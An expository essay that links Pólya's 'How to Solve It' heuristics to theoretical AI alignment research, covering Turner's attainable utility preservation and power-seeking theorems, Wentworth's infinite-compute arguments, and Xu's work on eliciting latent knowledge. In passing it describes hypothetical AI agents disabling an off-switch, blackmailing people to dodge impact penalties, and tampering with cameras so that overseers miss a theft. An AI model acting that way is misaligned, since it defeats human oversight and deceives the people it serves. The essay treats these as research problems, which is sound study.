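# Pólya's "How to Solve It" Heuristics in Theoretical AI Alignment Research

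## Pólya's heuristics and how LessWrong took them up

*How to Solve It* is a short book on mathematical problem solving by George Pólya (1887–1985), a Hungarian mathematician who taught in Zürich and later at Stanford. Princeton University Press published it in 1945, and it has since sold over a million copies. The book is about heuristics, which are questions or moves, such as "try a simpler case", that often help in finding a solution but don't guarantee one. Researchers who work on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, use several of the same moves. The book also has readers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI where much alignment research appears.

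### The book and its four phases

Pólya (1945) wrote *How to Solve It* for mathematics teachers and for students who want to get better at solving problems, though he hoped to interest anybody concerned with invention and discovery. As a student, he could follow proofs but wondered how anyone had invented them. His answer is a list of questions to ask oneself, followed by worked examples and a dictionary of 67 articles. The questions are deliberately general. A student could learn to ask "Do you know a related problem?" unprompted, but "Could you apply the theorem of Pythagoras?" is a bad question because it gives away the solution and doesn't help with the next problem.

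The list has four phases: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry out the plan, and look back. In Pólya's first example, a class goes through all four to find the diagonal of a rectangular room from its length, width and height.

To understand a problem, the students must identify its three parts. The *unknown* is what they seek, here the length x of the room's diagonal. The *data* are what they have, here the room's three measurements a, b and c. The *condition* relates the data to the unknown, here that x is the diagonal of a box with edges a, b and c. To make a plan, the students need a way to get from the data to the unknown. They have never solved a problem about the diagonal of a box, but they know how to find the length of a side of a right triangle, so they look for a right triangle that has the diagonal as a side. The room's diagonal is the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose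 other sides are the height c and the floor's diagonal y, and y is the hypotenuse of another right triangle with sides a and b. Carrying out the plan gives x² = y² + c² and y² = a² + b², hence x = √(a² + b² + c²).

At this point, when most students would shut their books, Pólya wants them to look back over the solution. He asks whether the formula uses all the data, whether it stays the same if length and height change places, as it should, and whether it becomes the formula for a flat rectangle if the height shrinks to zero. He then asks what else the result is good for, and has the class work out the length of the cables that hold up a flagpole.

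The phases are less tidy in practice because a person's idea of the problem keeps changing as they work. Pólya regarded coming up with a plan as the main achievement, and most of his heuristics are for people who don't have a plan yet.

### What to do without a plan

The basic advice is to work on a different problem for a while. Sometimes this is a *related problem* with a known solution, and the difficulty is seeing how to use it. An *auxiliary problem*, such as finding the diagonal of the floor, is one that we solve only because it may help with the original. We can see, or at least suspect, how we would use the answer, but we still have to find it.

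Working on an auxiliary problem is risky because it may waste time, and even solving it may not help with the original problem. Pólya calls two problems equivalent if solving either one solves the other, so the solution to an equivalent auxiliary problem also solves the original. In other cases, he tells the reader to check. Replacing the condition with a narrower one loses solutions, while a wider one lets in false solutions unrelated to the original problem. Someone who makes both changes in succession may lose track of the problem completely.

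A well-known maxim on this point has two versions. In a foreword to the 2004 edition, the mathematician John Conway credits Pólya with the advice that if you can't solve a problem, there is an easier problem you can't solve either, and you should find it. A one-page summary of the second edition, Pólya (1957), *How to Solve It*, opens with the same maxim, except that the easier problem is one you can solve. Neither version is part of Pólya's list. Both are reasonable advice, but the first leads you to the simplest problem you still can't solve and the second to one you can solve now.

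*Specialization* means turning from a problem to a narrower case of it. Suppose two ships sail in straight lines at constant speeds from known positions, and we want to find the shortest distance between them. It is hard to know where to begin because the positions and velocities can vary in so many ways. If one ship is at anchor, the answer is simply the length of the perpendicular from that ship to the other's course. Because motion is relative, subtracting one ship's velocity from both makes that ship stationary without changing the distance between them at any moment, which reduces the general problem to the special case. The special case would not have been enough without the remark about relative motion, and Pólya counts both as steps in the solution.

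Special cases can also refute a conjecture. One of Pólya's examples is the claim that in any triangle, the radius of the inscribed circle plus the radius of the circumscribed circle is at most the longest altitude. In an equilateral triangle the two quantities are equal, so the claim holds. A very flat isosceles triangle refutes it, because the circumscribed circle is very large while all three altitudes are close to zero. Pólya recommends extreme cases like this one, since people who make general claims tend to overlook them.

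### Letting one corner go: the square in the triangle

Another way to get an easier problem is to keep part of the condition and drop the rest. Pólya then asks how far the remaining part determines the unknown, and how the unknown can vary. Weakening or dropping requirements is called *relaxation*, and the alignment researchers Alex Turner and John Wentworth both rely on it.

His example is to inscribe a square in a given triangle, with two corners of the square on the base and one on each of the other sides. The unknown is the square, the only datum is the triangle, and the condition concerns all four corners. It is hard to draw a square that meets the whole condition, but easy to draw one with two corners on the base and one on the left side if the fourth can be anywhere.

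There are many such squares, small and large. Pólya's teacher asks the student to draw several and watch the free corner. Pólya ends the example by writing that if the student can guess that this corner moves along a straight line, "he has got it".

Let A be the left end of the base, with distances across measured from A. A point on the left side at height h is kh across, where k is a constant. A square of side h with two corners on the base and one on the left side therefore has its free corner at height h and (k + 1)h across. Both numbers are multiples of h, so every free corner lies on one straight line through A. The square we want has its free corner on the right side of the triangle. Cut the Knot's *Square Inscribed in Triangle* finds that corner by drawing any such square, then extending the line from A through its free corner until it meets the right side. A perpendicular and a parallel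 to the base from that point fix the rest of the square we want.

In a triangle with its base from (0, 0) to (6, 0) and its top at (2, 3), a trial square of side 1 has its free corner at (5/3, 1). The line from (0, 0) through that corner meets the right side at (10/3, 2), so the inscribed square has side 2. Its upper corners are at (4/3, 2) and (10/3, 2), which are 2 apart and lie on the two sides of the triangle.

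The trial square is wrong however carefully the student draws it. It helps because the wrong answers belong to a family simple enough to search, and the part of the condition that the student dropped picks out one member. If the free corner had traced a complicated curve, the method would have been much less useful.

### The inventor's paradox

*Generalization* goes the other way, from a problem or case to a wider class that contains it. The more general problem can be easier to solve. Pólya gives an example from solid geometry: given a straight line and a regular octahedron, find a plane through the line that cuts the octahedron into two equal volumes. If the octahedron is replaced with any solid that has a centre of symmetry, the answer is nearly obvious: the plane has to go through the line and the centre. Most of the work is in noticing that the solution depends on the octahedron's centre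 of symmetry rather than its eight faces.

Pólya calls this the inventor's paradox: the more ambitious plan may have the better chance of success. A second example shows the paradox in proofs. The sum 1 + 8 + 27 + 64 is 100, so the first four cubes add up to a square. Trying a few cases suggests that the sum of the first n cubes is always a square, and more exactly that it is the square of 1 + 2 + … + n, or (n(n + 1)/2)².

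The exact claim is stronger, and it is easier to prove. Suppose it holds for some n. The next cube adds (n + 1)³ to the sum, so the formula must grow by the same amount. It grows by (n + 1)²/4 × ((n + 2)² − n²), and since the last bracket is 4(n + 1), this equals (n + 1)³. The claim holds for n = 1, so it holds for every positive integer n. The same argument fails for the vaguer claim, because if we know only that the sum so far is *some* square, we can't tell whether adding the next cube gives another.

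Pólya adds that the larger plan must rest on "some vision of the things beyond those immediately present". In the first example somebody had already seen the centre of symmetry, and in the second, the pattern in the numbers.

### Working backwards: the two pails

*Working backwards* means starting from the desired result and asking what would have to come just before it. Pólya credits the clearest early description to Pappus, a Greek mathematician. Pólya's own example is the puzzle of how to bring back exactly 6 quarts of water from a river using only a 9-quart pail and a 4-quart pail.

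Most people start pouring. Filling the large pail and emptying what they can into the small one leaves 5 quarts, which is close, and they may go on like this until they hit the answer by accident. Pólya starts at the end instead, with 6 quarts in the large pail. What could have come just before? The large pail could have been full, if there had been a way to pour off exactly 3 quarts. The small pail takes exactly 3 quarts if it already holds 1. So the problem is now to get 1 quart, and that is easier, because 9 − 4 − 4 = 1. Anyone who has played around with the pails may already have seen this. Reversing the order gives the solution:

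| Action | 9-quart pail | 4-quart pail |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the large pail | 9 | 0 |
| Fill the small pail from it | 5 | 4 |
| Empty the small pail | 5 | 0 |
| Fill the small pail from the large one again | 1 | 4 |
| Empty the small pail | 1 | 0 |
| Pour the last quart into the small pail | 0 | 1 |
| Fill the large pail | 9 | 1 |
| Top up the small pail from it | 6 | 4 |

Pólya thought people resist this method because it means turning away from the goal. He compared them to a hen that runs back and forth in front of a fence with food on the other side, when she could walk around the end. The aimless pouring still has some use, because it teaches people that they can measure out 1 quart, and the backward chain has to stop at something familiar.

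### The uptake on LessWrong

In 2010 a LessWrong member posted *Problem Solving via Polya*, a summary of the book. It is mostly Pólya's list with a few added notes, such as the suggestion to check the weakest point of an argument first. The post recommends using the questions only when progress is blocked, which is faithful to Pólya, who thought it "simply stupid" to interrupt work that is going well. On this view the list is a training aid, and its questions become habits after enough practice. The post also warns that it is no replacement for the book, and that working on problems matters more than reading either.

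The post and the book have different audiences. The post's author expects the methods to be useful outside mathematics but gives no example. Pólya had also claimed that his questions apply to problems in any subject, though he admitted that nearly all his examples came from elementary mathematics. One commenter liked the questions about looking back so much that they proposed asking them after any decision. The proposal seems plausible, but it is an impression from reading a list.

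The summary is marked as related to "Tips and Tricks for Answering Hard Questions", a post by Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime LessWrong writer. LessWrong's *Problem-solving (skills and techniques)* page, which collects posts on the topic, linked to Pólya's book and two summaries of it when it was last updated in December 2025. It also lists Wei Dai's post. At least two other posts on that page also appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for alignment research. One is Stuart Armstrong's "How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading". The other is Johannes C. Mayer's "Focus on the Hardest Part First", whose title is nearly the opposite of Pólya's advice to find an easier problem.

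People in the same community read Pólya and do alignment research, but that doesn't show that the researchers got their methods from him. The summary and the topic page are about problem solving in general, and neither mentions an alignment researcher or training programme that recommends the book. Turner reaches similar advice by asking how one could solve a problem with unlimited computing power. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, bases his research loop on ideas from Paul Christiano and the mathematician Terence Tao. These methods are common enough among mathematicians that a resemblance to Pólya is poor evidence of his influence.

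### Theoretical alignment research

Theoretical alignment research uses argument, definition and proof to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. It aims to produce exact statements of what could go wrong, definitions of the properties a safe system should have, and training methods with an argument for why they would work. Counterexamples to such methods also count as results. Experiments on existing systems are useful but can't settle everything, because a test shows how one system behaved on certain inputs, while many of the worries concern systems more capable than any available for testing. Some problems are also hard to test directly, such as *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even where people cannot check. Scoring the AI's answers requires knowing the right ones, so the experimenter must choose questions that people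 can check and then argue that the result carries over to the rest. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a property such as honesty before they can measure it.

This makes Pólya's first phase much harder than in his book. In his foreword to the Penguin edition of *How to Solve It*, the mathematician Ian Stewart points out that researchers have to invent their own problems, which come without fixed hypotheses or a guaranteed answer. In Pólya's terms, the unknown in alignment might be a training method, and the data might be what we know about learning algorithms and human feedback. The condition is that the resulting system does what people intend, which nobody has yet stated precisely enough to use in a proof.

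## Solving an easier version of the problem first

Dropping the requirement on one corner of the inscribed square helped because every square that meets the full condition also meets the weaker one. In any relaxation, whatever solves the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so if the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. But solving the relaxed problem doesn't prove that the original can be solved, because the solution may depend on the freedom we added. In practice, people rarely prove that a relaxed problem is impossible. More often they fail to solve it, which is weaker evidence, but it does show that the requirements they dropped weren't the only obstacle.

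### Unlimited computing power

Unbounded analysis makes a problem easier by dropping all limits on computing power. Its standard example is chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal line of play. It labels each finished game as a win, loss or draw and works backward. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. The search is finite because a game counts as drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could finish it. Shannon then described programs that look a limited number of moves ahead and judge the resulting positions by counting pieces. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. That required several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning,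 which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move.

An answer can be useful even if it arrives 47 years early. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation determines the next, whereas a chess position doesn't determine the next move. Poe was right that a person was hiding inside the Turk, but his general argument was wrong because he lacked the idea of search, and a bigger machine wouldn't have given him that idea. After Shannon, people knew what they wanted to compute and needed a way to do it with less computation.

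### From side effects to attainable utility

Turner's *Problem relaxation as a tactic* (2020) takes Shannon's program as a model and doesn't mention Pólya. Turner describes how he found attainable utility preservation (AUP) in 2018, when he was due to spend the summer on impact measurement. The aim was to penalise an AI for side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room, without having to list them all. He had just published an argument that this problem had no clean solution. An AI that penalises itself for every broken vase will try to stop people from breaking vases too. If the penalty covers only damage that is the AI's fault, the AI has a reason to blackmail people into breaking vases in ways that don't technically count as its fault.

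Turner realised that he didn't know what "impact" meant. After an hour, he began adding assumptions to make the problem easier. Unlimited computing power didn't help, and neither did adding a perfect model of the world. The answer became nearly obvious when he supposed that he also had a utility function, a complete numerical description of what people want. He first thought of harmful impact as a fall in human utility, then changed this to a fall in *attainable* utility, the most that could still be achieved, because an action can do harm by making good outcomes harder to reach, even before anyone is worse off.

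Nobody has that utility function, so Turner had to drop the assumption that it was available. He had learned from the relaxed problem what kind of quantity to measure, and he then looked for a substitute for the utility function. He settled on penalising changes in how well the AI could pursue many different goals. Turner admits that he tidied the story for the reader. He was confused by the equation at first and needed weeks to see why it seemed to work.

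Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the formula. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, numbered i, which need not include the right one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. Writing ∅ for doing nothing,

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

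The agent's reward for an action is its ordinary reward minus λ × Penalty/Scale, where Scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). The designer chooses λ to set how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a robot can cross a room through a vase, for a reward of 1, or take longer and go around it, for 0.9. With three auxiliary goals and invented values, the sums look like this:

| | Do nothing | Through the vase | Around it |
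|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Goal 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Goal 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Penalty | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Penalty/Scale | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

With λ = 1, the robot gets 0.70 for breaking the vase and 0.85 for going around, so it goes around. With λ = 0.2, it gets 0.94 and 0.89, so it breaks the vase. Breaking the vase also improves the robot's prospects for goal 3, which adds to the penalty. The penalty includes gains because a robot that evades an operator who is about to switch it off becomes better able to pursue nearly any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain.

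Turner and colleagues tested the idea in five small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. They expected that, if success at one goal had little to do with success at others, they would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to discourage side effects, but five were enough. However, the version that learned without a model of its world failed the off-switch test, in which the agent has two time steps to disable the switch. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so a comparison over one step finds little difference. With a discount of 0.9 per step and "stay switched on" as the only auxiliary goal, the paper values disabling the switch immediately at 10 and waiting a step at 9, for a penalty of 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 10. Fixing this requires a model of the world, so that the agent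 can compare the action with several steps of inaction, and such a model is one of the things Turner had assumed at the whiteboard.

### Small worlds and power-seeking

AUP seemed to work because goals interfere with one another, and a year later Turner was trying to explain why. Alignment researchers already had the idea of instrumental convergence, that some subgoals, such as staying switched on, are useful for almost any final goal. Turner couldn't see why this would be true in general, so he turned to tiny deterministic Markov decision processes, which can be drawn as states joined by arrows. At each step, the agent picks an arrow and collects the reward of the state it reaches. After staring at one of these diagrams for half an hour, he remembered a paper that described such worlds by the paths open to the agent, and he spent the next half year proving what he could about them.

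Turner counts this as relaxation too. In Pólya's terms it is specialization, so a small environment could refute a general claim but not prove it. The general theorems needed their own proof.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

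Here γ is the discount per step, R(s) is the reward of the current state, V(s) is the most the agent can collect starting from that state, and the average is over possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down collects the same reward x at every step, so V(s) − R(s) is xγ/(1 − γ). The formula then gives x, which averages 1/2. If the agent can instead choose the better of two states and stay there, the average is 2/3, the expected maximum of two random numbers.

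The theorems don't depend on that way of drawing rewards. Suppose an agent can end up shut down or in one of two working states, and cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. Shutdown is best in two and staying on is best in four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version by rearranging rewards in the same way. If the futures reachable from one state include a relabelled copy of those reachable from another, most ways of shuffling the rewards give the first state at least as much power as the second, and under further conditions moving to the first tends to be optimal.

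Philosophers have questioned how much this shows about real AI. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the proofs concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that the step to gathering resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. He also replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland. If real agents would enter it, we have an easy way to make them safe. If they would instead recognise it as equivalent to shutdown, then counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic and finds "an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But he shows that an agent's options often can't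 be ranked by power without knowing its goals, so the idea may predict little except about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

Turner has been harder on his own work than either of them. A follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), dropped the assumption that agents act optimally and required only that changing a decision-maker's parameters can redirect it towards different outcomes. But in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence and wished he had left both topics much earlier. He thought he had stayed with them because it felt good to prove theorems about clearly bounded problems. A commenter defended the power-seeking work as a possible basis for systems without such incentives, and as a way to persuade machine-learning researchers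 that alignment is hard. By October 2024, Turner sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2019 paper because it treats reward as the agent's goal and might mislead people about what training produces. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites his criticism and leaves open whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a version of the AUP penalty among its safety terms, and Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt it to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from overseers. So the relaxation produced a method that later work could use, though not the general solution Turner had hoped for. One commenter on Turner's 2020 post thought that a key skill is to switch between asking whether an assumption would make a problem solvable and asking whether the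 assumption is justified. The power-seeking papers work out the consequences of their assumptions very thoroughly, and most of the later criticism is about whether those assumptions hold.

### Relaxing the wrong thing

Turner's recipe is to take the simplest instance that is still confusing, simplify it while keeping part of the difficulty, and work on that. It is easy to remove the difficulty by accident. Take the problem of tiling agents, which are AI systems that build successors or modify themselves while keeping their goals. If the agent had unlimited computing power, it might simulate its proposed successor exactly and check everything it would do. This solution is useless because an agent has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so each generation would be weaker than the last. It also removes the puzzle of how an agent could trust a successor whose actions it can't predict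 in detail.

The fix is to state the missing part of the problem as a new requirement. In this case, the agent must approve the successor by general reasoning about its design. Researchers then studied agents that search for logical proofs about their successors in a world with known rules. This version still assumes unlimited computing power, but it wasn't trivial, and they worked on it with pen and paper for about nine years. When a paper is suspiciously easy to write, that is a sign that its assumptions have removed the problem it was meant to address.

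A simplification can also hide the difficulty behind a symbol that nobody knows how to calculate. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal reward-maximising agent with unlimited computing power, and it assumes a barrier between the agent and the world that only observations and actions can cross. A real machine has no such barrier and can drop an anvil on its own processor. One could add a term for "the expected utility of all effects on the agent's own hardware" to the formula, but the difficulty remains unless somebody says how to calculate that term. A good check is whether one could write the program, given an impossibly large computer to run it on. Shannon could have written one that finds the best chess move, but somebody who defined the best move as the one with the highest "ideal goodness" would not know how to write the function that calculates it.

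Turner says that relaxation works badly when a problem isn't well-posed, and invites the reader to try relaxing the problem of free will. One commenter proposed a modest kind of free will, in which a partly random process suggests actions and a more orderly one filters them. Another had already objected that we control neither chance nor necessity, so a mixture can't give us control either. They had no agreed condition to weaken, so they couldn't tell whether the modest version was an easier form of the problem or a different problem.

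"Impact" wasn't well-posed either when Turner started working on it at the whiteboard, but the method worked there. I think the difference is that he had cases to check a definition against, such as the vase and the blackmail, so he could recognise a good one before he could give one.

### Who gets the extra power?

Wentworth's *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020) assumes unlimited data and computing power to identify which parts of alignment are hard. Both keep getting cheaper, so he treats any problem that more of them would solve as easy. This includes prediction, since we basically know how to predict as well as possible with enough of both. One way is to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones. Wentworth then asks what would still go wrong if an AI's model of the world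 worked like this, and expects those failures to be the hard problems.

John Maxwell objected in the comments that some failures appear only with unlimited computing power. His example was the "malign universal prior", the worry that some of the programs Solomonoff induction considers contain agents who would manipulate its predictions for their own ends. Nobody plans to run Solomonoff induction, so the problem might be a quirk of that method. Wentworth agreed that trouble with one unlimited algorithm doesn't make a problem hard. He argued that a relaxed problem can't be harder than the original, because every solution to the original is still available. Designers with unlimited computing power can use Solomonoff induction but don't have to, and if avoiding it solves the problem, the problem was easy.

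The reply is correct, but it limits what the original test can show. Extra power relaxes the problem only if the designer may decline to use it. Assuming that the AI predicts perfectly is different, because the designer then has to cope with a more capable system. For example, giving unlimited computing power to the person writing a code can't make secrecy harder, but giving it to the eavesdropper as well breaks most of the codes in use. Anyone who argues from unlimited computing power therefore has to explain what happens when the AI has it too. A failure that appears only when the AI has it may still be a useful warning about very capable systems, but it doesn't show that the original problem is hard.

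### Hard parts first or easy parts first

Even people who like relaxation disagree about where to start. In the 2025 post "So You Want To Make Marginal Progress...", Wentworth tells a parable about friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles before online maps. While one works out the main route, another finds a way from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, which looks like progress because it leads south. The main route turns out to be inland on Interstate 5, which goes through neither town. The friend solved the subproblem correctly, but the solution was useless because it didn't fit the rest of the trip.

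Wentworth gives the argument behind this in *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*. He calls a constraint taut if it is hard to satisfy later and slack if it is easy. If you have $1,000 for a holiday and flights cost $800, it makes little sense to choose hotels before looking at flights. His method is to relax the slack constraints, solve for the taut ones, and then adjust the plan. This doesn't work when we don't know which constraints are taut, but considering bad ideas can be a quick way to find out. Somebody who wants to put an object into orbit without a big rocket might think of lifting it with a weather balloon or throwing it off a very tall tower. Either would get the object to the edge of space, but it would then fall back down, because reaching orbit also requires going sideways fast enough, which is harder than getting high enough.

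Johannes Mayer argues in *Focus on the Hardest Part First* that if a research agenda needs solutions to A, B and C, and C turns out to be impossible, the years spent on A are wasted. The danger is greatest when A is fun and gives quick feedback. Mayer allows work on A if it helps with C or shows whether C is tractable, and objects only to doing A as a way of avoiding C. One commenter replied that C may have no solution, and suggested first asking whether most of the value is available without it. Mayer answered that his advice is for problems where a partial solution is worth nothing, and that alignment is one of them. The commenter didn't accept that alignment is such a problem, and much of their disagreement was about this.

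None of this is an argument against relaxation, because solving A means working on an easy part of the problem as it stands, whereas Turner's method simplifies the surroundings so that one can work on the confusing part sooner. But people can easily mistake "start with the hardest part" for "don't simplify". Olli Järviniemi complains of this in *Part 2*, a self-described rant about research culture on LessWrong. Järviniemi had taken such advice to mean that one should work out how to align a superintelligence from scratch, and ended up doing nothing, or something only loosely related. Among other things, Järviniemi writes, the advice "pushes away from learning from relaxations of the problem". Järviniemi changed course after joining an alignment programme and seeing researchers build on earlier work, run experiments and make modest improvements.

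Järviniemi presents this as one person's experience and doesn't claim to refute the arguments for doing the hard parts first. It is still relevant because research advice has to work for the people who read it. The parable also leaves out what the friend learned. Someone who has found a route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo has had some practice with maps and will probably find the next route faster. *How To Choose A Subproblem* points out that solving a problem makes you better at similar ones, which matters most to people near the start of their careers.

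## Moving between special cases, general rules and the desired result

After simplifying a problem, a researcher still has to get from the simple version back to the real one. Mark Xu describes a way of doing this in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, most of which came out of conversations with Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Xu thinks theory is much more like experimental work than like sitting in a room until a brilliant insight arrives, which is how he thinks many people imagine it. In his account, theorists look at data, form hypotheses and try to falsify them, but their data are thought experiments and toy models, which are deliberately simple settings that keep part of the real difficulty.

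### Xu's loop

Suppose we want an algorithm that does some task in every situation that might come up. Xu divides the work into four modes:

1. Decide what should happen in real cases.
2. Work out what that implies for cases simple enough to do by hand.
3. State a general algorithm that gives the right answer in the simple cases.
4. Look for a case where the algorithm gives the wrong answer.

After finding such a case, the researcher returns to an earlier mode, usually with a better idea of what they wanted. Xu typically spends a day or two in one mode and would start to worry after about three days, because he learns most by moving between modes.

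Deciding what should happen is harder than it sounds. If Xu thinks an outcome is bad, he checks whether he can tell a story in which it leads to harm. He wants a handful of answers precise enough to judge an algorithm by, but doesn't need one for every case. He also recommends trying a few "potshots", algorithms aimed directly at the real problem, in case it turns out to be easy.

Xu wants the simple cases specified completely, for example as circuits that combine true-or-false values with AND, OR and NOT, so that he can check whether the results he wants are consistent. "a AND b" means the same as "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)", so if he wants different results from the two, something is wrong with what he wants.

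To get from cases to a general algorithm, Xu assumes that if you can solve every case by intuition, your intuition must be following some algorithm, which you then have to extract. This only helps if the algorithm is reasonably unified. Xu says intuition often treats two kinds of case in unrelated ways. When it does, he looks for a precise line between the two kinds, or for a reason why the two treatments are actually the same.

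### The diamond in the vault

Xu's examples come from ELK, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduce it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary building that protects a diamond. The AI that runs the building uses a predictor to forecast what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and searches for the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. That sequence might tamper with the camera while somebody steals the diamond. A predictor that gets this video right must somehow represent the tampering, so the paper proposes training a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about what really happened.

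The obvious method, training the reporter on cases that people can label correctly, doesn't ensure that it stays honest in harder ones, because two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor knows into human terms, while the "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only in cases where people can't tell what happened, and those are the cases we need the reporter for.

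Christiano and colleagues look for better methods through a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a possible situation where it produces a bad reporter. To win, the breaker must argue that the reporter's answer is clearly wrong, and that the AI understands the question and knows the answer is wrong.

In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault and label the results, since whoever planned the tampering knows about it even if an observer doesn't. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. It would catch the tricks a person could plan but miss one that exploits physics nobody understands. The builder then uses AI assistants to teach people the missing science. The breaker replies that training a predictor may take far fewer resources than gaining the same knowledge through science, so people with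 similar resources may never catch up. Finally, the builder searches directly for whatever picture of the world would let people predict best. But that picture may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people who adopt it won't be able to say whether the diamond is there.

Xu considers most of these proposals potshots. He thought they had a real chance of working, but none did. When ARC offered prizes for new ideas in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its researchers could still describe how each strategy they had thought of might fail.

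### Two cameras

Xu then turned to much smaller cases. Let d mean that the diamond is in the room, and let hx and hy mean that somebody has hacked camera x or camera y. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if somebody has hacked that camera:

x = d OR hx

y = d OR hy

One possible reporter says "yes" when both cameras show a diamond, which is the rule "x AND y". Xu also considers a more cautious rule, "d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the eight cases are:

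| d | hx | hy | x | y | x AND y | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

The bold entries differ from d. "x AND y" equals d OR (hx AND hy), so it is wrong only when there is no diamond but both cameras show one.

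The eight cases need not be equally likely, so counting them doesn't give a probability. If each camera has a 1% chance of being hacked and the hacks are independent, both cameras will be fooled about an empty room once in 10,000 times. If anyone who hacks one camera always hacks the other, this happens once in 100 times. An AI that searches for plans that look good on camera will tend to pick plans that fool both cameras.

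The cautious rule never reports a missing diamond as present, but it denies the diamond in three of the four cases where there is one. Xu asks whether that is acceptable but doesn't settle it. To do so, he would have to decide whether he wanted the reporter to answer "Is the diamond there?", which the rule gets wrong in those three cases, or "Is the diamond there, with both cameras working?", which it gets right. He also suggests letting an obstruction (ox) block a camera, so that x = (d AND NOT ox) OR hx. Then "x AND y" can also miss a diamond that is there.

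Now suppose that a single hack h controls both cameras. Then x and y are both d OR h, so a diamond without a hack gives the same readings as a hack without a diamond, and no rule that uses only the readings can distinguish the two cases. Looking inside the model doesn't help either. Swapping d and h changes nothing, so a reporter that can see both variables still can't tell which one people mean by "diamond". With two separate hacks, the reporter had a clue, because d affected both cameras and each hack affected only one.

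When Xu derives an impossibility like this, he goes back to the real case and asks what structure the simple model lacks. He leaves that question open here, but one candidate is the diamond's weight. We could add a scale with the reading z = d, but the symmetry returns if the hack reaches the scale too. Another candidate is causes, such as the action that sent new code to the cameras. Including them separates the variables even if the hack reaches every sensor, but the reporter then needs a reason to count that cause as tampering. So the impossibility applies to the simple model, and to get past it a reporter must use more than the variables' effects on the sensors.

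### Tao and Pólya on special cases

Xu quotes Terence Tao's long account of how people solve major problems. They solve a toy case with some method A and then try A on the full problem. This fails, but A works for a few more cases. Eventually they realise that A depends on some property P and conjecture that P always holds. When somebody finds counterexamples, they take the simplest one, notice that it resembles a problem in another field, and adapt method B from there. After years of this, they may have two families of methods that each handle one kind of case, and a new conjecture that every case is of one kind or the other. If that conjecture implies the original result, they have made a major reduction.

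Xu similarly asks whether all the cases he has tried share some property that his algorithm relies on. A complicated algorithm may pass every test only because the simplest answer happened to be right each time. Unlike Tao's mathematicians, who know throughout what they are trying to prove, Xu keeps revising what he wants. A counterexample may therefore show that his algorithm is wrong or that he wanted the wrong thing.

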